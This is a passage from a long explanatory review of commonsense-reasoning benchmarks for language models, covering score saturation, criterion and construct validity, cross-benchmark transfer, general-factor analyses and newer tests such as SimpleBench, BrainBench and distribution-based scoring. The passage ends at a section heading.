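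Sap and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's mistakes came from its training text. Writers leave out what readers already know, and most stories describe one character's thoughts more than anyone else's. The larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than the smallest, so the researchers doubted that making models bigger was the best way to improve them.

The conclusion about GPT-3 itself has held up fairly well. Some of the gap came from faulty items and from scoring each answer option separately. But even on the items Mousavi and colleagues later judged sound, GPT-3 scored only 63%, compared with 90% for GPT-4.

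The doubts about size have held up less well. Sap and colleagues list a score of 73% for PaLM, a larger Google model, in their appendix. In March 2023 they added results for newer models, tested on a sample of 400 questions without solved examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.3%. Training models to follow instructions also helped. With the same scoring method and no solved examples, the original GPT-3 scored 45%, a version trained on instructions scored 53%, and one trained with human feedback scored 55%.

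Sap and colleagues didn't take GPT-4's score as proof of near-human social ability. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some of the data in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that contains the Social IQa development questions. They also pointed out that GPT-4 scored only 59% on ToMi's questions about what characters believe, where guessing would give 50%. Errors in ToMi's answer key may partly explain that low score, although Sap and colleagues had already removed some faulty questions.

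Newer models don't score much higher than GPT-4 on the full Social IQa set. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged about 80%. If errors in the answer key limit a sound reasoner to roughly 85% to 88%, as estimated earlier, there is little room for improvement.

### Who still uses these tests?

Leading laboratories have probably stopped reporting scores on commonsense benchmarks, though the evidence is indirect. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of academic knowledge and mathematics, and prefer harder ones. It doesn't discuss commonsense benchmarks, but these are older than MMLU and are meant to be easy for ordinary adults, so developers have at least as much reason to drop them. None of the four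 commonsense benchmarks is among the top ten in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks tests partly by how well they separate models and how widely developers use them.

Researchers who build small models still use these benchmarks. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a study of how to choose training text, includes HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande among its tests. The 2026 ranges in the table come from *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models. The report compares small models such as Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B before any training to follow instructions. These models still score well below humans, but many are hard to tell apart. On WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, and all the models fall within a ten-point range.

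When the top models' scores are this close together and can hardly rise further, researchers call a benchmark saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks, using the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. They counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning a result of at least 0.7.

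That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For example, their method treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best scores 94%, the saturation is 0.91. With all 10,000 questions, the same gap is about three standard errors and the saturation is close to zero. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

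One account of saturation uses the best observed score as the ceiling instead of 100%, so a test can be saturated while models still get many questions wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty. Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, or only that the test can no longer distinguish between them. On this account, saturation is good news if the test was valid to begin with.

### Three ways to read a human-level score

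If a general model does as well as people on a benchmark without training on its questions, one explanation is that it has acquired the knowledge the benchmark tests. This explanation is more plausible than it was for RoBERTa, because a model that hasn't trained on thousands of similar questions has had less chance to learn the question writers' habits. It also fits with how language models learn. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns "more and more aspects of the world, of people". He was arguing from the training method, not from commonsense scores, but if he is right, we should expect high scores.

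In April 2024, Nature ran a headline claiming that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in a newsletter post, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the builders hope to measure.

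Mitchell gives four reasons why a score can mislead:

- The questions may have been in the training data.
- The model may have trained on very similar questions and learned patterns that work only for those.
- It may use shortcuts. One system for recognizing skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, since doctors more often photograph malignant growths next to one.
- Scores may not predict performance in the real world as they do for people.

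The first three are reasons to doubt that a model would do as well on new questions, and researchers can check each one separately. Mitchell's position is that a benchmark score can't settle whether models have common sense, so she could be right even if they do. Elazar goes further in Ananya's article, saying that a high score on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. Taken literally, this is too strong, because training on Social IQa improved results on COPA, although BERT's training on SWAG carried over poorly to HellaSwag.

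Some people see this skepticism as a refusal to accept results. The LessWrong post *nobody is doing ai benchmarking right* complains that when AI passes a test, critics usually either pretend it didn't happen or deny that it means anything and change the criteria. It suggests that some of them wouldn't change their minds until AI had put millions of people permanently out of work. But the post also concedes part of Mitchell's point, that high scores on narrow benchmarks could come from training on what those benchmarks test. It emphatically rejects this explanation, though the scores alone can't rule it out.

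In 2012, Levesque and colleagues wrote that a system passing their test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, would almost certainly be showing behavior that counts as thinking in people. Ten years later, two of them called a high score on it weak and unconvincing evidence of commonsense reasoning.

Other critics had expressed doubts long before any system did well. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, as Kocijan later did. In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the authors whether they would really be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed. These critics can't have raised their standards in response to the scores.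 Kocijan and colleagues quote the warnings at length and say they were correct.

### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

Levesque and colleagues tried to avoid this question by judging only behavior. They did answer the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a system could give all the right responses without understanding anything. They thought such a system was possible in principle but highly unlikely to fit inside our universe. A list of prepared answers to every possible sentence, for example, would be impossibly long.

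This is a good argument against a giant list of answers, but it doesn't account for simpler methods. RoBERTa could use about 40,000 examples to learn patterns that worked on one type of question, so it didn't need an answer for every possible sentence.

Kocijan and colleagues care about how a model reaches its answers mainly because the process affects what else the model can do. If a model answers the trophy question correctly by working out what fits into what, it should also be able to help someone pack a suitcase, but if it relies on patterns peculiar to pronoun questions, it probably can't. On this view, people who disagree about the process also expect different results on other tasks, so testing models on those tasks can partly settle the disagreement.

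The Yale Review essay argues that people learn by acting in the world, with bodies and motives of their own, and that any "world models" language models have are unlike ours. Even a perfect score on written questions wouldn't answer this objection. But the objection is much less relevant to whether a model can be trusted with an everyday task, since a system might do the task well in a way that people don't.

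### Does failing a variant cancel the original success?

Mitchell wants researchers to test whether models can handle changes in wording and in the underlying situation. Ananya describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues that tested changes in wording on entailment problems. They took sentences that six language models had classified correctly and paraphrased them without changing the meaning. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face." On datasets they hadn't been trained on, the models changed as many as 58% of their answers. In that worst case, a model kept 42% of its correct answers, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three labels.

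That result is strong evidence against the original score, because the models failed on reworded versions of the same sentences. Failure on harder questions is weaker evidence. The Yale Review essay cites a word problem in which Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Some models did much worse when researchers added irrelevant details like this. A distracted person might be misled too, so a fair comparison needs people's scores on the changed questions. Later tests use many such trick questions.

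Researchers can take both successes and failures seriously. Sutskever, for example, believes that training on text produces real knowledge of the world, but said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

How much a failure counts depends on what the original success was supposed to prove. The ARC Prize, a competition built around puzzles that are easy for people, considers general AI achieved only when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI can't, as a member of the organization explains in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. Under this definition, one reliable failure outweighs any number of high scores, and replacing a solved test with a harder one doesn't change the standard.

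This makes sense for a claim that a system can do everything people can, since one counterexample disproves that claim, but it would be too strict for a claim that a model knows an everyday fact. A model that answers the trophy question correctly in many wordings but gets a riddle about kiwis wrong may still know that big things don't fit into small containers.

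## Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

A university can check its entrance exam by comparing students' exam scores with their later grades. If students with higher scores tend to get better grades, the exam has criterion validity, meaning that its scores predict performance on outside tasks that need the same ability. The same check works for commonsense benchmarks. If Social IQa measures social reasoning, models that do well on it should also be better at recognizing sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes.

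Models that score well on Social IQa should also do better on sarcasm tests than their general ability explains. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Similarly, a large, well-trained model beats a small one on most tests, so Social IQa scores could correlate with sarcasm scores even if the two tests measured no social skill in common.

### Twenty-three models on eight outside tasks

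In 2026, Gevers and Daelemans tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. They used 23 open models from six families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral), dating from 2022 to 2024 and ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model took Social IQa, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, a revised version of each, and eight outside tasks. Each also took three control tests that need little common sense: one on grammar, one on algebra, logic and college mathematics, and one on graduate-level science. The researchers used log-likelihood scoring throughout.

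They compared the tests by rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of *n* models, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 0.8.

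The last column below shows whether models that ranked higher on the commonsense benchmarks also tended to rank higher on the task. Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that counts every answer category equally, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items | Did the rankings go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes |
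| SARC7 | What type of sarcasm a remark contains | About 100 | Yes for accuracy, less consistently for macro-F1 |
| CEI | How a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | No |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | Several rankings went in opposite directions on macro-F1 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | No |
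| TimeDial | Which time or duration fits a conversation | 60 | No |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical actions makes sense | About 100 | Yes |

Averaged over all eight tasks, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six positions. Two random orderings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 positions on average, so these benchmarks are only a little better than choosing at random when picking a model for an unspecified task. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task usually shared at most one model. But the results varied widely across benchmarks and tasks. For example, WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.883.

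That figure is surprising, because WinoGrande is about what pronouns refer to and has little to do with beliefs. Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are easier to predict because, like the benchmarks, they have the model pick the option that fits a described situation. If so, some of the agreement may come from the shared format.

The missing correlations are also hard to interpret, because several of the tasks are very small. With only 31 items, a model that would get half of all such questions right could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68% on CEI. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation:

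observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the differences between models' scores that isn't due to chance. If it were 50% for CEI and 100% for Social IQa, even perfectly correlated abilities would produce scores with a correlation of only about 0.7. The researchers had removed ambiguous and unnatural items from several tasks, which made the remaining answers more trustworthy but left fewer of them.

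Noise can't easily explain the significant negative correlations on Implicature. Perhaps the better models are worse at noticing what a sentence suggests, but the scoring method may also be responsible. The same answer labels repeat from item to item, so a model's general preference for one label can affect its results. The researchers corrected for such preferences, but the correction may not remove their effect completely.

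### Is it more than general ability?

The 23 models differ so much in overall quality that some strong correlations are to be expected. Nine of them belong to the two oldest families, Pythia and OPT, which are the only ones not trained to follow instructions. If these nine took the bottom nine places in two rankings and the order was otherwise random, the rank correlation would still be about 0.72. Yet neither ranking would help anyone choose between two of the newer models.

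Gevers and Daelemans therefore calculated partial correlations. They estimated each model's expected rank on a benchmark from its size, family and results on the control tests, and did the same for each outside task. They then checked whether models that did better than expected on the benchmark also did better than expected on the task.

None of these partial correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because eight benchmarks and eight tasks make 64 pairs, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers say some of the estimates remained large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

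The experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship. With 23 models and so many things to control for, a partial correlation has to be roughly 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. So the result isn't good evidence that the benchmarks measure nothing beyond general ability.

A second method gave the benchmarks more credit. The researchers left out one family at a time, fitted a formula to the other five, and used it to predict how the missing family would do on each task. They measured success as follows:

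*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. These are the results for accuracy on the two most predictable tasks:

| Information used | False Beliefs | TRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and control tests | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus commonsense scores | 0.48 | 0.45 |

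Commonsense scores also helped somewhat to predict performance on Presupposition. The predictions beat guessing the average on only one of the two measures for Implicature and Indirect Requests, and on the only meaningful measure for TimeDial. They were always worse than guessing the average for CEI and SARC7. The rank correlation and the predictions were both good only for False Beliefs and TRIP.

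The gains on those two tasks are evidence of something specific to common sense only if the controls measure general ability well. College mathematics and graduate-level science are very hard for small models from 2022, so many of the 23 models were probably guessing. Size is also a poor guide to ability across model families, since OPT's 66-billion-parameter model is older and much less capable than many smaller ones. HellaSwag and PIQA are easy enough to separate weak models from very weak ones, so their scores may have improved the predictions simply because they measure general ability better than the controls do. A control test of similar difficulty, such as simple trivia, would help distinguish between these explanations.

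### Do social benchmarks predict social tasks best?

If the benchmarks measure separate kinds of common sense, Social IQa scores should best predict performance on social tasks, and PIQA and HellaSwag scores should best predict performance on physical ones. Gevers and Daelemans tested this by comparing how well a benchmark predicted tasks in its own area and in other areas, and how well different benchmarks predicted the same tasks.

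Social IQa scores predicted performance on social tasks better than on other tasks, but no better than the other benchmarks did. This is probably because the social group includes False Beliefs and SARC7, two tasks whose rankings correlated with commonsense scores in general. So the difference between social and other tasks shows only that two of the social tasks are easy to predict.

Physical and event-related tasks fit the expected pattern best, though not consistently. Across all pairs, benchmarks that matched a task's subject correlated with it more weakly than benchmarks that didn't. On this evidence, a company that wants a model for a social task has no good reason to give Social IQa more weight than WinoGrande.

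### Why didn't the revised benchmarks predict better?

The revised benchmarks fix some of the faults in the originals. GoldenSwag and the filtered Social IQa leave out bad items, while WinoWhat and a version of PIQA called PIQA-RUP reword the originals. If those faults were what kept the scores from predicting other tasks, the revised versions should predict better. The table shows each benchmark's average rank correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks:

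| Benchmark | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQa | 0.279 | 0.282 |

Three of the four revisions made almost no difference, as expected if the faulty items affect all models similarly.

WinoWhat is the exception, with a correlation with False Beliefs of only 0.351, compared with WinoGrande's 0.883. Rewording the sentences may have removed something that helped good models on the originals, such as the typical phrasing of a Winograd problem. In that case, part of WinoGrande's success as a predictor came from something that has little to do with common sense. But all the models in the original WinoWhat experiment did worse on the paraphrases. If many of the 23 models scored close to chance on them, their ranking would be largely random, and WinoWhat would be a poor predictor of performance on any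 task.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Another way to look for a shared ability is to train a model on one commonsense benchmark and see whether it improves on the rest. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, argue that a model with common sense shouldn't lose much accuracy on a different benchmark. They had published detailed results in 2020, in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, after fine-tuning RoBERTa on each of five benchmarks in turn and testing it on all five. One of the benchmarks was CycIC, a set of questions from the makers of Cyc, such as what immediately follows 2 p.m.

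The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing that remained when it was trained on a different benchmark.

| Tested on | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another | Guessing | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 75.6% | 62.8–70.2% | 50% | 50–79% |
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 49.0–61.1% | 25% | 41–62% |
| ART | 81.9% | 62.8–68.8% | 50% | 40–59% |
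| Social IQa | 76.9% | 49.3–53.1% | 33.3% | 37–45% |
| CycIC | 81.1% | 35.1–50.8% | 20% | 25–50% |

Accuracy fell in all 20 combinations. The researchers measured the loss as a percentage of the original accuracy without adjusting for guessing, which makes the loss look smaller on tests with fewer answer options. For example, after training on Social IQa, RoBERTa lost 16% of its accuracy on ART and 28% on HellaSwag, but it kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing on both.

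Even the advantage RoBERTa kept probably didn't come from the training. In a 2020 experiment by Ma and colleagues, it scored 47.3% on Social IQa, 65.5% on ART and 67.6% on PIQA without training on any commonsense questions. Its scores after training on a different benchmark were only a little higher, and some were lower. The two experiments set up RoBERTa differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on thousands of questions from one benchmark helped very little on another. The 2019 experiment in which Social IQa improved results on COPA was an easier test of transfer, because the model also trained on COPA's own questions.

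Gevers and Daelemans also found that their four original benchmarks ranked the 23 models almost identically, with an average correlation of about 0.92. This seems to conflict with the transfer results, but both make sense if the scores of models without special training mostly reflect what they learned from general text. A model that learned more from it would do better on every benchmark, while fine-tuning would mainly add habits that work on one. Shen notes in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* that the transfer experiments didn't include GPT-type models. Their results therefore cast doubt on the scores of fine-tuned models, such as UNICORN, more than on those of the general-purpose models people use today.

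### One score for knowledge and reasoning

A benchmark can also be a poor predictor because its items require different abilities. In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden differences in CommonsenseQA and three sets of science questions. One CommonsenseQA question is where all animals live, and the options are the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Most people see the answer at once, but it depends on the word "all", which rules out places where only some animals live.

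To estimate how much reasoning an item needs, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B reason through it several times. They kept the attempts that reached the gold label, chose the one that used the fewest separate facts, and counted the facts in it that weren't already in the question. They compared the third of the items with the lowest counts to the third with the highest. The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

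| Model | Easiest third | Hardest third | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 59.3% | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 75.4% | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 67.7% | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 74.7% | 10.4 |

Before fine-tuning, both models had smaller gaps on the other benchmarks than on CommonsenseQA, but they always scored lower on the hardest third. If Lian and colleagues are right that the gap comes from hidden reasoning, two models could both score 72%, one because it lacks knowledge and the other because it reasons poorly. They could then perform very differently on an outside task that depends mainly on knowledge or mainly on reasoning.

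The count may not measure reasoning, however. Llama generated the difficulty ratings and was also tested on the questions, so its explanations may have been longer for questions that were hard for it for any reason. Gemma's similar gap shows that the ratings aren't peculiar to Llama. But both models may have done poorly on badly written items, which require a long explanation to reach a doubtful gold label. Comparing the ratings with a human audit of the items, like the one Mousavi and colleagues did for Social IQa, would show how much of the gap comes from faults in the questions.

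### What would justify calling it common sense?

Like commonsense benchmarks, many other benchmarks have little evidence of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were of disputed concepts. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third compared their results with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

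These percentages depend on judgment, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The search also found just 14 candidate papers from 2018 and 2019, when most of the commonsense benchmarks came out, so the review describes later benchmarks better than these. But Bean and colleagues do discuss commonsense tests directly. They say these tests mix reasoning with existing knowledge, and advise builders to test the knowledge separately.

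Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should decide how an ability relates to other abilities before writing any questions. These expected relations form a nomological network. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then test many models and check whether scores on related abilities correlate (convergent validity) and scores on unrelated abilities do not (discriminant validity).

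He prefers this approach to two others from psychology. The first requires that an ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for a language model. Under the second, researchers judge whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score, but this does little to define the ability. A web of relations gives the word a meaning that researchers can test. It's also much easier to build for models than for people, because people won't take hundreds of exams.

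The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", since scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests don't measure what their names suggest. Freiesleben accepts that correlations don't prove a common cause, but replies that a common cause would produce them, so their absence is evidence against one.

On this view, if "social common sense" is a separate ability, Social IQa scores should be more closely related to scores on tests of sarcasm and false beliefs than to scores on tests of pronouns or physical tricks. The 2026 experiment didn't find this pattern, but that alone doesn't show whether the benchmark is bad or the idea of a separate social ability is wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because the methods for building benchmarks are still immature. This is reasonable for a first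 failure, but if researchers blamed the benchmark every time, no result could count as evidence against a separate social ability.

### Is common sense one ability?

Common sense could be a single ability, a set of separate ones, or just general capability under another name. Each possibility predicts something different:

| If common sense is... | Then we should find that... |
|---|---|
| One ability | Commonsense tests of all kinds go together, even among models of equal general ability |
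| Several abilities | Social tests predict social tasks best, and physical tests physical ones |
| General capability | Commonsense scores go along with scores on most other tests, and add nothing once we know how capable a model is |

The evidence is weakest for separate abilities, since matching benchmarks to tasks by subject didn't help predict performance. Scores on the four benchmarks correlate at about 0.92, as we would expect if they measured a single commonsense ability, but general capability would also produce this correlation.

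Models that score well on commonsense benchmarks also tend to score well on tests of other subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared published scores on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande, and tests of mathematics and programming. All 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande and a set of competition mathematics problems, so common sense and mathematics may be partly separate abilities. However, some of the correlations are based on as few as five models.

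Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. Psychologists who apply methods like this to people's test results typically find one general factor that accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the differences in scores among 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks.

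The general factor may be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it accounted for 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The 64% figure comes from four models, as he acknowledges. With so few, the largest factor would account for at least a third of the differences whatever the scores were.

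A general factor might also be little more than model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 varied reasoning tasks. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. He then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve, because accuracy levels off near guessing and near 100%. This produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The second was strongest on tasks such as spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event, which are fairly close to what people call common sense.

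Kearns's own results cast doubt on his conclusion that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. A version of his analysis with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced nearly the same three factors, so the curve seems to have split up the general factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something other than size makes models good at many tasks, and the amount and quality of their training text are obvious candidates.

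The three factors also haven't proved to be better predictors. On held-out tasks, the new model had a lower average error than an existing method based on a dominant factor (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sarcasm-and-causes factor therefore only hints that common sense might be partly separate from other abilities. The evidence would be stronger if the factor also appeared in Social IQa, PIQA and similar benchmarks, which weren't among the 19 tasks.

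General capability explains the evidence best, especially for the small and medium-sized models that researchers still test this way. But if it were the full explanation, more capable models should also have done better on tasks such as Implicature and CEI, and they didn't. The small size of those tasks and the scoring method may be the reason, but nobody has shown this. The strongest models of 2026 may also be different, since the experiment included none of them. Their scores on the old benchmarks are so close together that ranking them would mostly reflect chance.

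Researchers could separate common sense from general capability by comparing models that do equally well on mathematics, grammar and factual tests but differ on commonsense benchmarks. If the models with higher commonsense scores also did better on large, varied tests of everyday situations, the benchmarks would be measuring something that the other tests don't.

Models could have common sense even if their benchmark scores didn't predict their performance on other tasks. Correlations describe differences between models, not how much any of them knows. If every model knew that a trophy can't fit into a smaller suitcase, they would all get the same score on a test of that fact, and those scores couldn't be used to predict which model would do better at anything else.

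## What do other ways of testing common sense show?

Multiple-choice questions give the model a list of possible answers, count only one as correct, and don't require a reason. Researchers have tried to avoid these weaknesses by using trick questions, open questions with many good answers, written explanations, and sets of tests modeled on psychology.

### Trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks whether someone should walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The person has to drive, because the car needs to get there. In a similar test by the company Opper AI, most of the 53 models recommended walking to a nearby car wash.

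This is closer to the cockroach problem than PIQA is. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the agency, so the model must notice that this matters, even though the short distance suggests the wrong answer. Tang thinks the models know that a car has to be present for a repair or a wash but fail to use this knowledge.

BrainBench has 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around one kind of trap. Models answer in their own words, and another language model marks the answers right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models, at 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. GPT-4o got every question wrong in the rental car category. Random guessing between walking and driving would have been right half the time, so the mention of a short distance must have misled it.

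With 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to rank the four Claude models, which scored between 74% and 80%. Tang reports that extended thinking helps with some traps and hurts with others. But judging by the published totals, each model gave only 15 answers per category, so a 20-point drop is a difference of three answers.

A bigger problem is that BrainBench has no human baseline, so nobody has tested its claim that any adult can answer the questions within seconds. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the answer marked correct, which could mean that all eight models share a weakness or that the answer key is wrong. One doubtful question is about getting a boat repaired at a dock 100 meters along the shore. The marked answer is to sail there, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail, and the owner could sensibly walk over to ask for a tow.

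SimpleBench does have a human baseline. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. It keeps the multiple-choice format, with six options. Philip wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early version of the benchmark's website, that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models scored below 50%. The later human baseline was 83.7%. The model scores below come from SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025 and from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard in September 2026.

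| Model | Leaderboard date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | November 2025 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 Pro | November 2025 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The best models have therefore caught up with people on this test. It's less clear that they have surpassed people, because the human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. That leaves a margin of error of about five points, even before allowing for differences between those nine people. They also missed about one question in six, so the questions are harder than the benchmark's name suggests. BrainBench's scores are from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better on it too.

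### Do failures make a fair sample?

Tang chose BrainBench's categories by collecting questions that models were known to get wrong. Its scores therefore don't measure how often a model fails on everyday questions. For example, a model that answers 980 out of 1,000 everyday questions correctly would score 50% on a benchmark made from its 20 failures and 20 of its successes.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, has a similar problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from failures that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions and kept each one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to have "Shock Value", meaning that it looked absurd for such a capable model.

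The requirement of one failure is less strict than it sounds, because five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to fail. If each attempt had a 99% chance of success, a question would have an 18% chance of meeting it (1 − 0.99²⁰). The shock requirement probably distorts the sample more, since it favors strange mistakes over ordinary ones. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a contest that continues the search for failures, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail.

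Collecting failures is a good way to find faults, but to estimate how common they are, researchers would have to choose the questions before seeing any model's answers, for example by sampling everyday requests at random.

### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Many everyday questions have more than one good answer. *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of why someone boils water. People usually do it for tea or cooking, but those without clean water may do it to kill germs.

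Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether a model gives each answer to a commonsense question about as often as people do. Their dataset has 101 questions about details that a short sentence leaves out, such as where someone is putting cheese on a pizza, or with what tool. For each question, 100 crowdworkers answered in their own words. ProtoQA, a dataset from 2020, had also collected many answers per question, but it scores a model's answers as a ranked list.

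They first group the human answers by meaning, so that "kettle" and "teapot" count as the same answer. They then ask the model the same question many times and sort its answers into those groups. Finally, they compare the two sets of shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = sum over all groups of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave an answer from the group, and *q* is the model's share. The result is zero if the shares are identical, and it becomes large when the model neglects an answer that many people give. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add one dummy answer to every group. These invented numbers show how it works:

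| Reason for boiling water | 100 people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making tea | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Cooking | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Killing germs | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Divergence from people | – | 0.21 | 1.40 |

If a multiple-choice question had tea marked as the correct answer, both models would usually get it right. The divergence shows that Model B never gives the other reasons.

On the 46 test questions, GPT-4's divergence was 0.66, while a new group of 30 people had a divergence of 0.06 (lower is better). A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProtoQA did slightly better than GPT-4, with 0.61, although it was a far weaker model. The score probably depends a lot on how varied a model's answers are, so the gap between GPT-4 and people doesn't show that GPT-4 had much less common sense.

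The comparison also favors people, because each of the 30 only had to give their own answer, while the model had to imitate a crowd. One person asked 100 times why people boil water might say "tea" every time and score as badly as Model B. It would be fairer to ask both people and models to estimate how 100 others would answer, much as participants in Nguyen and colleagues' survey were asked what most people would think.

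Scoring is also difficult to automate. The best automatic version had a correlation of 0.73 with scores based on sorting the answers by hand, compared with about 0.25 for ProtoQA's method. But the correlation fell to around 0.2 when the answers and their order were right and only their proportions were wrong, which is the kind of error the new measure was supposed to catch.

### Explaining the answer

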